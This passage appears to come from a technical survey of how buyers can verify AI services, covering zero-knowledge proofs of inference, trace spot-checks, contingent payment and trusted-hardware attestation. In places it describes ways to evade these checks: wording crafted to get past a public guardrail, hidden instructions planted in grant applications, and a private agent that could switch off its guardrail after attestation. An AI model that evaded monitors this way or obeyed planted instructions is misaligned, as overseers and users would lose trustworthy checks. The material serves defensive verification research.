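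The model was a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters. Trained on answers alone, it was right 99.8% of the time but proved nothing. After transcript learning, it was right on 98.8% of the test pairs and proved its answer on 60.3%. Verifier feedback raised the share of answers it proved to 78.3%, but took four million iterations. Adding the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm to the transcripts gave the best result, 96.0%. The model also proved answers for pairs that needed more steps than its training examples showed, so it had not just learned to copy out those steps.

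With plain transcript learning, well over a third of the answers were right but came without a valid proof. A buyer who pays only for proved answers refuses these, and the seller has to raise its price to cover the loss. At 96.0%, this loss nearly disappears. The experiment shows that a neural network can learn to produce witnesses, which would matter for tasks where no conventional program finds them. It doesn't show that anyone should buy this service, since Euclid's algorithm finds both the divisor and the proof at once on any computer.

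Wider use of the current methods is limited because they need a separately trained model for each task, as Amit and colleagues acknowledge, and because somebody has to write the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that this work relies on hand-crafted verifiers, and explores learned ones instead. A learned verifier could cover tasks that nobody knows how to specify exactly, but without a proof of soundness, a seller can search for wrong answers that fool it. Training with feedback from checkers has become common for large language models, and Amit and colleagues count this as an application of their method. Those checkers are often test suites like the faulty ones used in the coding benchmarks, and passing one is much weaker evidence of correctness than convincing a sound verifier.

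### Proving something about an output nobody has seen

In all these cases the buyer reads the output before the seller gets paid. Escrow makes that acceptable for a delivery plan, but the buyer of a chip design could copy it during the inspection and refuse to pay. If the checker runs on a public blockchain, competitors can read the design as well. The seller therefore has to prove that the output meets the specification before showing it to anyone.

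Such a proof takes much less computation than a proof about the model, because it covers only a run of the checker. Checking sixty stops takes perhaps a few thousand arithmetic operations, whereas a large language model performs billions to produce one token.

The proof system needs the specification in algebraic form, such as the polynomials of Gabbay, which equal zero exactly when the specification holds. Suppose the wholesaler has two heavy orders, of 500 kg and 400 kg, which can't share a van because of the 800 kg limit. Two vans are free. Let u and v be the numbers of the vans that carry the orders. The specification says that u is 1 or 2, that v is 1 or 2, and that u + v = 3, which forces the vans to be different. It becomes

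P(u, v) = (u − 1)²(u − 2)² + (v − 1)²(v − 2)² + (u + v − 3)².

The assignment u = 1, v = 2 gives 0 + 0 + 0 = 0, so it meets the specification. Putting both orders in van 1 gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. The nonsensical assignment u = 0, v = 3 satisfies the last condition, but the first two terms are 4 each, so P = 8. Squaring keeps every term from going below zero. Without it, an error of +1 in one condition could cancel an error of −1 in another, and a bad plan would pass.

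A rule that applies to every stop becomes a sum with one term per stop, so longer plans need longer witnesses. The length of a witness also depends on how the rule is written. Gabbay's example defines powers by repeated multiplication, so a witness for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ must record 1,001 steps. Gabbay also gives an equivalent definition that halves the exponent each time. It needs only 11 steps, so a seller would have far less work to do to prove it.

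The polynomial alone doesn't keep u and v secret, because the buyer needs them to evaluate it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the seller can instead commit to u and v and prove that they make the polynomial zero without revealing them. Many proof systems rely on the fact that two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points. If the verifier compares them at a random point from an enormous range, a false claim of equality almost certainly fails, so one comparison can replace checking every condition.

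In Gabbay's scheme, the certificate attached to an agent's action contains the proof, and the receiving system refuses any action whose certificate fails. The scheme is a design, and its future work includes benchmarking the resources needed to generate proofs.

The buyer needs a proof that the particular values the seller has committed to and will hand over make the expression zero. A proof that some values do so is useless to the buyer, because everyone already knows that the two orders can go in two vans. Proving this about the committed values takes some care when the circuit is secret.

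### A secret circuit and a public specification

Chip makers buy parts of their designs from other firms. The function of such a part may be public, as with the S-box, a component of the AES encryption standard that replaces each byte with another. The seller keeps secret how to build it with few gates. The buyer worries about mistakes and about hidden malicious logic that activates only on a rare input, which a simulation with sample inputs can easily miss. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (Shen, Huang and Jin, 2026) lets the seller prove that the secret circuit gives the same outputs as the public specification on every input.

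They start from a standard construction that connects both circuits to the same inputs, compares each pair of corresponding outputs, and combines the comparisons into one wire that carries a 1 whenever any pair differs. The circuits are equivalent exactly when no input can put a 1 on that wire. The seller then translates the combined circuit into clauses, each a set of simple conditions joined by "or". An AND gate with inputs a and b and output c becomes three clauses: "a or not c", "b or not c", and "not a or not b or c". A final clause states that the comparison wire carries a 1. If the circuits are equivalent, these clauses cannot all be true at once.

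The witness is a derivation of that contradiction. Each step takes one clause that contains x and one that contains "not x", and merges the rest of the two into a new clause. The derivation is complete when a step produces an empty clause. The seller commits to every clause, and the buyer verifies each step on the committed values without seeing them.

An earlier protocol could already prove a contradiction in zero knowledge, but only for clauses that everyone could read. Shen and colleagues noticed that hiding the clauses would let a seller cheat by putting "x" and "not x" in the secret part, deriving a contradiction from those two alone, and so "proving" that any broken circuit was correct. They therefore also require that the public clauses match the specification, that the secret clauses be consistent by themselves, and that the two sets share only the input and output wires.

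These checks appear to let a seller add a secret clause that fixes the first input at 0. The secret part would still be consistent, but the proof would cover only half of the possible inputs. A careful buyer should also ask for proof that the secret clauses are the ones real gates produce.

Shen and colleagues tested 37 small circuits on one server, with 80 GB of memory for each party. An optimised version merges some steps, which saves time but reveals more about the shape of the derivation.

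| Circuit | Clauses in the secret circuit | Steps in the derivation | Time | Time, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-bit adder | 162 | 2,565 | 5.9 s | 2.9 s |
| 4-bit multiplier | 246 | 16,250 | 53 s | 20 s |
| 5-bit multiplier | 436 | 100,619 | 424 s | 160 s |
| 6-bit multiplier | 683 | 667,234 | 4,125 s | 1,455 s |
| AES S-box | 700 | 236,862 | 4,951 s | 1,763 s |

The S-box took about 83 minutes, or 29 with the optimisation. It had fewer steps than the 6-bit multiplier but took longer, because the protocol pads every clause to the length of the longest, and the S-box has much longer clauses. Each extra bit in the multiplier makes the proof eight to ten times slower. At that rate, an 8-bit multiplier would take more than a day even with the optimisation, and tests on larger circuits ran out of time or memory. Secrecy accounts for most of the time. An ordinary solver that can read the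 circuit checks the 4-bit multiplier in 0.008 seconds, about 2,500 times faster than the optimised protocol.

The S-box result is less impressive than it looks because an S-box has eight input bits and therefore only 256 possible inputs. Shen and colleagues cite earlier systems that run a hidden circuit on test inputs in zero knowledge, and running all 256 would also prove equivalence, probably with far less computation. A derivation is worth the extra work when there are too many inputs to try, as with a 64-bit adder, which has 2¹²⁸ pairs of inputs. For large designs, Shen and colleagues suggest proving each module separately, which is how chip designers already keep ordinary equivalence checks manageable.

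### Exchanging the secret for the money

After a successful proof, the buyer knows that the seller has committed to a good output but still doesn't have it. Whichever side moves first, the other can walk away. A zero-knowledge contingent payment makes the two transfers depend on each other. For a secret delivery plan it works as follows:

1. The seller encrypts the plan with a random key k and sends the buyer the encrypted file along with h = H(k), the hash of the key.
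2. The seller proves in zero knowledge that the key behind h decrypts this file to a plan that the checker accepts.
3. The buyer verifies the proof and locks the price in a contract on a blockchain. The contract pays the seller if it reveals a value whose hash is h before a deadline.
4. The seller reveals k and collects the money. The buyer reads k from the blockchain and decrypts the plan. If the deadline passes without k, the money goes back to the buyer.

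Outsiders can also read k, but they can't use it without the encrypted file. The contract computes a single hash, without receiving the plan or running the checker, so the cost on the blockchain is the same for any kind of output. Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer who had proposed the scheme some years earlier, used it in 2016 to buy the solution to a Sudoku puzzle.

In 2017 Matteo Campanelli and colleagues found a flaw in how people had put this into practice. The short proofs in use at the time needed a setup, a set of public parameters that someone has to generate from secret random numbers. Anyone who knows those numbers can forge proofs, so the natural solution was for the buyer, not the seller, to generate the parameters. But the promise that a proof reveals nothing also assumes an honest setup. A dishonest buyer could choose malformed parameters so that the seller's proof leaked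 part of the solution, and then leave without paying.

The seller can prevent this attack by testing the parameters before using them and refusing any that are malformed. The parties can also generate the parameters jointly, so that neither knows the secret numbers, or choose a proof system that has no secret setup. Even a seller who has committed to its model and hired good cryptographers could overlook the attack, because it relies on the parameters, the one component the buyer supplies.

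The same researchers also considered purchases in which the buyer pays for the proof itself. A customer of a storage firm may want to pay for evidence that the firm still holds a file. If the firm proves this first, the customer has what it wanted and no reason to pay. Selling a secret output raises a milder form of this problem, because the buyer learns before paying that an acceptable output exists. For an open mathematical question or a suspected fault in a chip, knowing this may be worth most of the price.

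*Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (Yao, Barahimi and Ravi, 2026) applies contingent payment to agents that buy documents. The buying agent first compares offers without being able to read them. Each provider encrypts its document under a joint key, so that neither it nor the buyer can decrypt alone. The buyer computes a relevance score and a hash on the encrypted document. Before helping to decrypt the results, the provider checks that they don't reveal the text, since a dishonest buyer could pass off a piece of the document as a "score". The buyer then picks the best offer. The chosen provider encrypts the document again with a fresh key and proves that this key decrypts the file to the document with the agreed hash. Payment then follows as above.

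The proof in this protocol guarantees that the buyer receives the document it scored. Whether the document is true or useful depends on how good the scoring function is, and a provider who knows the function can write text that scores well.

Deadlines create another risk. Once the seller sends the key k to the blockchain, the buyer can read it, sometimes before the network has confirmed the payment. If the buyer can delay confirmation until the deadline passes, it gets both the plan and its money back. Yao and colleagues cite work on contracts that resist bribery and similar manipulation. A simpler precaution is to set a generous deadline and have the seller reveal the key early or not at all.

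If the proof takes too much computation, the parties can skip it and let the buyer challenge a bad file instead. Shen and colleagues mention this option, known as optimistic fair exchange, for circuits. In one version, the seller commits to the encrypted file piece by piece, the buyer locks the payment in a contract, and the seller reveals the key. The contract then holds the payment for a short period. If the decrypted file fails the checker, the buyer gets the money back by sending the contract only the failing step and the few pieces of the file needed to recompute it. An honest seller does almost no cryptographic computation, and a dispute makes only a small part of the file public. But the buyer has to be online and run the checker before the period ends, because after that the contract pays the seller even if the file is bad.

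## Proving which hidden model and pipeline produced the output

A buyer needs a process claim when nobody can check the output directly. If the wholesaler asks an agent to forecast next month's orders, no program can decide today whether the forecast is good, so the wholesaler has to rely on the track record of the model that made it. A buyer also needs a process claim when the contract names a model by its measured quality. A seller may charge extra for a model that mislabelled only 0.4% of photographs in a fair test, and the buyer pays the extra to avoid checking any labels.

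Sellers have reasons to switch models quietly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) notes that large models are expensive to run, so a provider may substitute a smaller or compressed one when demand peaks. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) describes a vendor that fine-tunes a model to be safe and unbiased, which somewhat reduces its performance, then publishes the safety results but serves the original model. The paper compares this to Volkswagen, whose cars ran cleaner during emissions tests than on the road.

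### Why running the model again does not settle it

An output can be checked by running the advertised model again on the same input and comparing the results, but this requires the weights, which the seller wants to keep secret. If the seller does the re-run, the check isn't independent. An arbiter could do it without the buyer seeing the weights, but the seller would have to trust the arbiter with them. Anchuri and colleagues also give a protocol in which two servers run the model and a short exchange reveals which one is wrong. Both servers need the weights and at least one must be honest, so the protocol suits open models better than secret ones.

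Even two honest runs may produce different text. Computers round after each floating-point operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different sum. The order depends on the hardware and on how many requests run together. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that one changed token (a word or piece of a word) changes every token after it.

When the weights are public, a check can include a tolerance for small differences between honest runs. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) ran the same models several times in batches of different sizes and added up the differences in the scores each model gave to all possible next tokens. Honest runs differed by at most 10.9 in total, while a copy of the model with a single extra step of training differed by at least 471. A buyer could therefore easily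 tell the two apart by re-running the model, if that were allowed.

### From weights to a proof

A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets the seller prove that it ran the model correctly without anyone else rerunning it. Before the job, the seller publishes a commitment to its weights.

It then has to define the model as an exact function. Solberg's Sable, an open-source prover, replaces the usual floating-point model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Every rounding step and token choice has exactly one permitted result.

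Next, the seller turns each layer into equations that use only addition and multiplication. Suppose a neuron has inputs 5 and 4 and weights 3 and −2. Its sum is 3·5 − 2·4 = 7. If the model then divides by 4 and rounds to the nearest whole number, the result is q = 2. The equations cannot divide, so the prover supplies q together with a remainder r, and proves that

7 + 2 = 4q + r, with 0 ≤ r ≤ 3.

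The added 2 makes the division round to the nearest whole number instead of always down. The only solution is q = 2 and r = 1. Without the limits on r, a dishonest seller could claim q = 0 and r = 9, so every rounding step needs a range check as well as an equation.

The proof system calculates modulo a prime number p, as a clock does modulo 12. In Sable, p is about 2.1 billion. If a sum could exceed p, a seller could replace it with a number that differs by p, and the equation would still hold. Solberg therefore gives limits for every quantity in the model. For example, a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers is at most about 540 million, well below p.

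Some steps are hard to write as sums and products. For example, softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to one, needs exponentials. The usual solution is to publish a table of permitted input–output pairs and prove that every pair in the run appears in the table. This proof counts, modulo p, how often the run uses each pair, so a false pair that occurs exactly p times would count as zero. Processing 16,384 tokens takes about 700 billion lookups, far more than p, so Sable splits them into batches of fewer than p lookups.

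Most of the remaining arithmetic consists of matrix products, which many provers handle with the sumcheck protocol. It relies on the same idea as Freivalds's random test. The verifier asks for one random combination of a layer's outputs. Over several short rounds, each with a new random challenge, the prover reduces the claim that its answer is correct to claims about two values, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from its weights. The claim about the inputs becomes a claim about the previous layer's outputs, and the process continues back to the prompt, which the verifier knows. The verifier checks the claims about the weights against the commitment without needing the weights themselves, and the whole check takes far less computation than running the model.

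Each value computed from the weights still reveals a little about them. A zero-knowledge system masks these values with random numbers, but Sable does not. Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 Sable proofs and recommends the current version of Sable for open models.

A language model usually picks each token at random from the likely ones. If the seller chooses the random numbers, it can keep trying new ones until it gets a reply it likes. Sable prevents this by deriving the random numbers from a number the client supplies.

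### What proofs cost in 2026

In 2024, South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove one inference by a language model with 250,000 parameters, and the prover's key file took up 219 GB. The same year, a specialised system called zkLLM proved inference for models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer, which keeps each piece to about 3.6 KB. One piece, covering the feed-forward half of a layer, takes about 6.3 seconds to prove. *NanoZK* reports measurements of complete layers only up to a width of 128, and its figures for a model the size of GPT-2, released in 2019, are projections.

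Two newer systems, Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve, handle much larger models. The figures for both come from Solberg, who developed Sable.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion |
| Machine | one RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPU | one H100 GPU |
| Speed | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 s, about 44 per second | about 111 tokens per second, in batches of 24 windows of 1,024 tokens |
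| Proof size | 134.8 MiB | about 18.8 MB |
| Weights hidden | no | yes |
| What a proof covers | every token of the reply, the random choices and the stopping point | by default, the one token that follows the window |

These results supersede the limits that Allen and colleagues and Sharma put on the size of model a proof can cover. A Sable proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and Solberg puts its cost at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. That cost hardly matters for a delivery plan that sells for $20, but it would be prohibitive for a service that answers customers' questions for a fraction of a cent.

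The last row of the table matters more to a buyer than the speeds. FlashProve's default proof shows only that the committed model gives one particular token the highest probability of coming next in a text. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Neither setting checks random choices, and a reply that the seller has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. The contract should therefore state exactly what the seller has to prove. Because the weights are hidden, each FlashProve commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches.

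The slowest steps to prove differ from the slowest steps in an ordinary run. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which proves facts about training, breaks down the proving time for four models with over a billion parameters on 512 tokens. Softmax takes 56 to 64% of that time, while the large matrix products of the linear layers take only 4 to 6 seconds in total. Softmax works on a grid that compares every token with every other, so long inputs take especially long to prove.

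The exact whole-number model also differs slightly from the floating-point original. Solberg found that for Qwen2.5-32B the two agree on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions, and that the exact version predicts text somewhat worse, with a perplexity 8.3% higher. For two newer Qwen3 models, the exact version scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The proof covers only the exact version, so the seller should run the test on that version rather than rely on the original's score.

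### Tying a test score to later answers

The idea of proving such a score for a secret model goes back to earlier work on small networks, but South and colleagues turned it into a general method. It has four steps:

1. The seller publishes H(W), the hash of its weights W.
2. It runs the model on every question of a public test and publishes each answer with a proof that weights with the hash H(W) produced it.
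3. Anyone can verify the proofs and count the correct answers.
4. When a customer later asks a question, the seller returns the answer with a proof that contains the same hash.

In the last step, the matching hashes show that the model that received the score also produced the buyer's answer. Without this step, the buyer would know only that a good model exists.

If the seller publishes every answer, a competitor can train a copy of the model on them. The seller can instead produce a further proof that all the individual proofs are valid and that the answers add up to the stated score, and publish only the score. But publishing only the score rules out some later challenges. South and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system with good overall accuracy that works much better on white and male faces. An auditor could find this disparity from a full list of answers but not from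 a single percentage. A buyer who cares about particular groups of cases should ask for a proven score on each group before the seller seals the rest.

Proven tests have become much faster to run. At the 2024 speed, a test of 1,000 questions with one-token answers would have taken about 32 days on one machine for the quarter-million-parameter model. At Sable's speed, a test of 1,000 questions of 4,096 tokens each would take about 26 hours and cost about $64 for a model with 32 billion parameters, though without hiding the weights.

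The seller can also save most of the cost of step 4. South and colleagues suggest a "predict, then prove" arrangement, in which the seller delivers the answer at once and the proof later, or only if the buyer challenges the answer. Buyers can challenge at random or when an answer looks suspicious. If the seller uses a cheaper model for one answer in ten, 30 random challenges have about a 96% chance of catching at least one of those answers.

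A proof made after a challenge shows that the committed model can produce the answer, but not that it did so when the customer asked. This doesn't matter if the model has only one possible answer to each question. If it picks tokens at random, however, a challenged seller can search for random numbers that make the committed model give the answer that a cheaper model produced. For a one-word label, this could take a few tries. The parties should therefore fix the random numbers when the customer places the order.

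### Checking a random path through the model

Anchuri and colleagues avoid most of the work by checking only a few of the model's calculations. The seller first commits to the model's weights using a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that lets it later reveal any single value and prove that the value was among those committed. It then runs the model as usual and commits to the trace, the list of all intermediate values, in the same way.

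The buyer then picks a random value in the output layer. The seller opens this value, all the values in the previous layer that feed into it, and the weights that connect them, so that the buyer can redo the calculation. The buyer picks one of those earlier values at random and repeats the check until the path reaches the input. Checking a single random value would be much weaker, because two models often agree closely in their early layers. A path has to connect the output to an input that the seller cannot change.

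For a model with 7 billion parameters on a consumer GPU, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a zkLLM proof on the same machine. The new proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB, but the buyer can check it in 12 milliseconds.

These savings depend on trace separation, the assumption that models with very different outputs also differ in many intermediate values. Anchuri and colleagues tested it on the basic and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, whose weights differ by only about 5%. On 25 texts, the average difference between the two models' intermediate values grew from about 0.01 in the first of 32 blocks to 0.27 in the last, and every path they tested showed a difference.

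They also tried to forge traces by searching for intermediate values that would support a false output. Over about 3.5 million paths through Llama-2-7B, no forgery came closer than 0.373 to the honest values. On a deliberately easy target, a tiny network that classifies irises, 2.5% of forgeries passed when the tolerance for the average difference was 0.0046, and none passed when it was 0.001. The buyer therefore has to set a tolerance that allows for rounding errors in an honest run but not much more.

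These distances are weaker evidence than they seem because they measure how far a forged trace lies from an honest run, which the buyer doesn't have. The buyer can only test whether the opened values are consistent with one another. A seller could run the advertised model honestly up to some layer, change one value, and continue honestly. Everything after the change might be far from the honest run, yet only one calculation would be wrong. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that checking a single path finds such a change with a probability of at most 1/N in a layer with N values. In a layer of 4,096 values, a typical width for Llama-2-7B, this is about 0.02%. They leave protection against arbitrary cheating with language models as an open problem.

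Checking more paths makes the buyer more likely to catch a change, but it also reveals more of the model. Each path checked exposes the weights that lead into one value per layer. In a fully connected layer, the chance of catching a change to one value equals the expected share of the layer's values whose weights the buyer sees. For the buyer to have a 95% chance of catching the change, the seller has to reveal about 95% of that layer's weights.

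One query leaves most of the weights hidden from the buyer, but a buyer who kept the openings from about 12,000 queries would have nearly all the weights in a layer 4,096 wide. Anchuri and colleagues propose wrapping the openings in a zero-knowledge proof. The proof would cover a much smaller computation than the whole run, but they have not built it. For now, the buyer also has to supply the random path themselves, because a single path misses too many forgeries for the Fiat–Shamir heuristic to be safe.

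The method can deter a seller that provides thousands of answers a day and would lose a large deposit if a buyer caught it using another model. It gives much less protection for a single valuable answer, where the seller might take the trouble to change just one number.

### Hiding test tokens in a secret prompt

Pal and colleagues assume the model's weights are public and instead hide the user's prompt from the company that runs the model. This suits a seller whose agent combines an open model with secret prompts and runs on rented machines. The seller is then in the user's position, and wants to know that the machines' owner ran the right model.

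The method requires a way to compute on a prompt without seeing it. Secure multi-party computation, for example, splits the prompt into random-looking shares for two servers, neither of which can reconstruct it alone. The user adds three test tokens at random positions, with settings that prevent them and the real prompt from influencing each other. A trusted party has already computed the scores that the right model gives for many such triples. The user compares the returned scores with this list and accepts if the total difference is below a threshold of 15 to 20. The provider cannot see which tokens are the test, so it cannot run the right model on only those tokens.

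The threshold separated honest from dishonest runs without error in experiments on Llama and Qwen models, with 50,000 triples per model. Compressing the weights to 8 bits changed the scores by at least 3,499. Even reducing the rank of a small Llama model's weight matrices from 2,048 to 2,047 changed the scores by at least 833.

A provider can still cheat by skipping part of the prompt. With 128 real tokens and three test tokens, a provider that leaves out one token at random passes 98% of the time, and one that leaves out half the tokens passes about one time in eight. To prevent this, Pal and colleagues add one of 100 possible noise patterns to the real tokens. A small program reads the pattern back from the model's final values with about 99% accuracy. A provider that skipped a token could only guess its pattern, with a 1% chance of being right.

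But that accuracy is too low for the rule that every token must match. If the reading errors were independent, an honest provider with 128 tokens would pass only about 28% of the time. Relaxing the rule would reduce these false alarms, but it would also let a provider skip a few tokens.

The method is no longer especially fast either. It took about 38 minutes to generate 100 tokens with Llama-2-7B on an A100 GPU, while zkLLM took about 10 hours. Sable proves 4,096 tokens of a much larger model in a minute and a half, although it runs on a newer GPU and does not hide the prompt from the machines' owner. The three test tokens add little computation for users who already use private computation, but others have little reason to adopt it just for this check.

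Two kinds of cheating remain possible. If the two servers collude, they can reconstruct the prompt and find the test tokens. If the provider does the random sampling of output tokens, it can choose any token with a non-zero probability and claim that it was sampled by chance.

### From one model to a whole pipeline

An agent usually does more than call a model once. The delivery planner might get driving times from a map service, call a language model twice, run a route solver, and use its own program to pass results between them. A proof for one model call doesn't cover the other steps. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain. In such a case, the buyer needs evidence that the agent did the work, rather than the developer.

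The VET framework starts with an identity document for the agent, which lists the model and every tool, along with how a buyer can verify what each one returned. The hash of the document is the agent's identifier, so the seller cannot change a component without changing the identifier. The sample document, for a trading agent, lists OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose output the buyer verifies through notarised transcripts, and a price feed, which a committee of seven confirms. It also contains hashes of the code that writes the requests and reads the replies.

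When the agent runs, it produces an execution trace that records each model output, tool call and result. Every call comes with its own proof. The buyer checks all of these proofs and that the result of each step enters the next one unchanged. Grigor and colleagues prove that this combination is sound, but only against attackers that every component proof can withstand. An attacker who can bribe the committee behind the price feed could therefore get a false trace accepted, even if the proof for the model is flawless.

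For services that the agent reaches over the internet, Grigor and colleagues recommend Web Proofs, which use the ordinary encryption of web traffic. The seller connects to the service together with a notary. Each holds part of the secret keys, so neither can complete the connection alone, but only the seller can read the messages. The notary then signs a commitment to the transcript, and the seller can show the buyer parts of the transcript while hiding others, such as passwords and its own prompts.

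The service doesn't have to change anything, and the calls typically take less than three times as long as direct ones. The overhead depends on the length of the transcript, not the size of the model.

The blacked-out parts stay hidden from the buyer and the notary, but the company that runs the model sees every prompt in full. A transcript also proves only what the server sent back. Grigor and colleagues assume that the server runs the model it claims to run. This is reasonable if the seller builds its agent on another company's model, but if the seller also runs the server, a notarised transcript proves only that the seller sent the answer. A seller with its own secret weights still needs a zero-knowledge proof or trusted-hardware attestation for that component.

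A seller can also use a hidden prompt to pass off a person's work as the model's. Suppose the planner's last call to the model contains a blacked-out passage that says "repeat the following plan", followed by a plan that a person wrote. The transcript is genuine and the model did return the plan, but the process claim is worthless. To rule this out, the seller can put a commitment to its standing instructions in the identity document, then prove in zero knowledge that the hidden text contains only those instructions and the recorded results of earlier steps. The buyer should insist on this proof for any hidden text that can influence the answer, but not for a password.

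Grigor and colleagues also do not guarantee anything about results that are never delivered. The seller can run the agent ten times, deliver the result it likes best and delete the others, and the proof for the delivered result will still be valid. This is harder if the buyer supplies a number for each job that fixes all the random choices, but the seller can still rerun the agent when live data, such as the price feed, have changed.

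### A faithful run of a bad model

South and colleagues point out a limit that faster provers will not remove. A provider can train a model to do well on one particular test, commit to the model, prove its score, and then serve exactly that model. All the checks pass, but customers still get poor answers. Drawing new tests at random after the provider has committed to the model prevents this, but it does not improve the model.

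Suppose a fair test shows that a model mislabels 1% of photographs, and a customer orders 10,000 labels. About 100 will be wrong. The seller can prove that the advertised model produced every label, including the wrong ones. If the contract promises only the use of that model, a customer who challenges a wrong label will lose. To have any claim to a refund, the customer needs a promise about the labels themselves, such as a maximum error rate for the batch.

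## Using trusted hardware to keep the model closed

Trusted hardware supports the same process claim as a zero-knowledge proof of inference, with far less extra computation. It can also cover the seller's whole program, including the code that passes results from one model call to the next. But the buyer has to trust the companies that build and run the machine, and still needs some way to find out what the attested program does without reading it.

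### One attested job

Suppose the seller of the delivery planner rents a server with trusted hardware from a cloud company. The seller wants to hide the planner's weights from both the cloud company and the wholesaler, and the wholesaler wants evidence that the advertised planner produced its plan. The job goes as follows:

1. The seller loads a program onto the server. The program contains the code that runs the planner, but the weights stay encrypted.
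2. Before the program starts, the processor computes a hash of its code and settings, called the measurement. Changing a single line of code gives a different measurement.
3. The program creates a fresh pair of keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking signatures. The processor signs an attestation that contains the measurement, the public key and a random number that the seller has just sent, which rules out an old attestation.
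4. The seller checks the attestation. If it comes from a genuine processor and has the right measurement, the seller sends the key to the weights over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected memory.
5. The program decrypts the weights, computes their hash, reads the order list x and produces the plan r.
6. The program signs the hash of x and r together with the hash of the weights.
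7. The wholesaler checks that the attestation's signature leads back to the manufacturer's published certificate, that the measurement is the expected one, and that the signed hash matches its own order list and the plan it received.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe a variant in which the trusted hardware signs the hash of x and r directly, with a new attestation for every response. Creating each attestation took about 98 milliseconds on their server, and checking it took 5.

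The hash of the weights in step 6 is easy to forget, but if the program didn't sign it, the seller could load a cheaper model and still pass every check. The weights arrive after the processor has taken the measurement, so the measurement doesn't cover them.

### Whom the buyer has to trust

The buyer has to trust the manufacturer, because anyone with the manufacturer's signing keys could produce a valid attestation for a machine that protects nothing. The buyer also has to trust the firmware that isolates the program. In Jin and colleagues' system, the buyer has to trust Amazon for both, since Amazon's software isolates the program and its certificate backs the attestation.

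How much other software the buyer has to trust depends on the product. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares six products. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of one application. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so a seller can move an existing service in without rewriting it, but the buyer then has to trust everything in that virtual machine. A large model normally runs on a GPU, and products that protect only the main processor cannot protect weights in the GPU's memory. NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to that memory.

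Even if all of this hardware works perfectly, the buyer may not know what the attested program does. Suppose one program runs the planner, while another forwards the order list to a dispatcher in an office and signs whatever plan comes back. Both have a measurement and can produce a valid attestation, but a wholesaler who may not read either program sees only two strings of letters and digits. Forough and colleagues point out that attestation is only as useful as the buyer's ability to interpret the identity of the code. Either someone the buyer trusts must have read the program, or the seller must arrange the job so that less of the code needs to be read.

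### A public layer around a private agent

Jin and colleagues publish one part of the program and keep the rest secret. The public part is a wrapper that contains a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's actions and responses for unsafe or false content. The hardware measures the wrapper, which then loads the developer's private agent and handles all its inputs and outputs. Users can compute the expected measurement from the published code, so they can confirm, without seeing the agent, that the guardrail ran.

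The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and ran it as a Telegram chatbot that gives users an attestation on request. They then tampered with a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification caught every change, which shows that the software works as designed.

The guardrails themselves were much less reliable. Llama Guard 3, which looks for unsafe content, found only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its alarms were false. Loki, a fact-checking tool, caught 81% of the false statements, with 29% false alarms. A developer can also study the public guardrail and search for wording that gets past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof while misleading its users. They warn against advertising proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

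The private agent could also attack the wrapper from inside. If it can run commands in the protected memory, it may be able to switch off the guardrail after the measurement. To prevent this, Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only prompts and other material that cannot execute. In their experiments, both the agent's model and Llama Guard ran on outside services, so the attestation covered the requests to those services but not the models that answered them.

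The same design works better with an exact checker. The wholesaler's acceptance program could replace the guardrail, and the wrapper would sign only plans that pass. The buyer would then have evidence for the output claim before seeing the plan, as with a zero-knowledge proof, but the seller would only have to run the checker once.

### Approving a secret rubric in advance

Some acceptance rules have to stay secret. For example, if a funding agency uses a language model to score grant applications, applicants who know the rubric can tailor their applications to it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a system that keeps both the model and the rubric secret but lets outsiders check that the agency used the approved versions.

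When the agency adopts its policy, it publishes a signed list of hashes, one each for the model, the rubric, the prompt template and the software that runs them. The list goes into a public log, so the agency cannot quietly replace it. The hardware measures all four components when it starts. An applicant can compare the measurements with the list but cannot read the components themselves.

Applicants may try to cheat too, for example by hiding instructions for the model in white text or in a file's metadata. The agency therefore hashes the original file, converts it to plain visible text, hashes the result, and records anything suspicious. The program signs both hashes with the measurement, the time and the scores. A human panel then makes the funding decision.

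An applicant can use this record to prove that the agency scored the application with the wrong rubric or changed the scores afterwards. The conversion takes place outside the protected memory, so an auditor has to repeat it to find out whether a page went missing. Bicakci lists a flawed rubric, a poor model and biased training data among the problems that attestation does not solve.

The agency also has a conflict of interest if it maintains the list that others use to check it. Bicakci would prefer an independent custodian, such as a regulator. But a custodian who holds only hashes can detect a change to the rubric without being able to judge whether either version is good, so someone independent still has to read the rubric in confidence before the agency adopts it.

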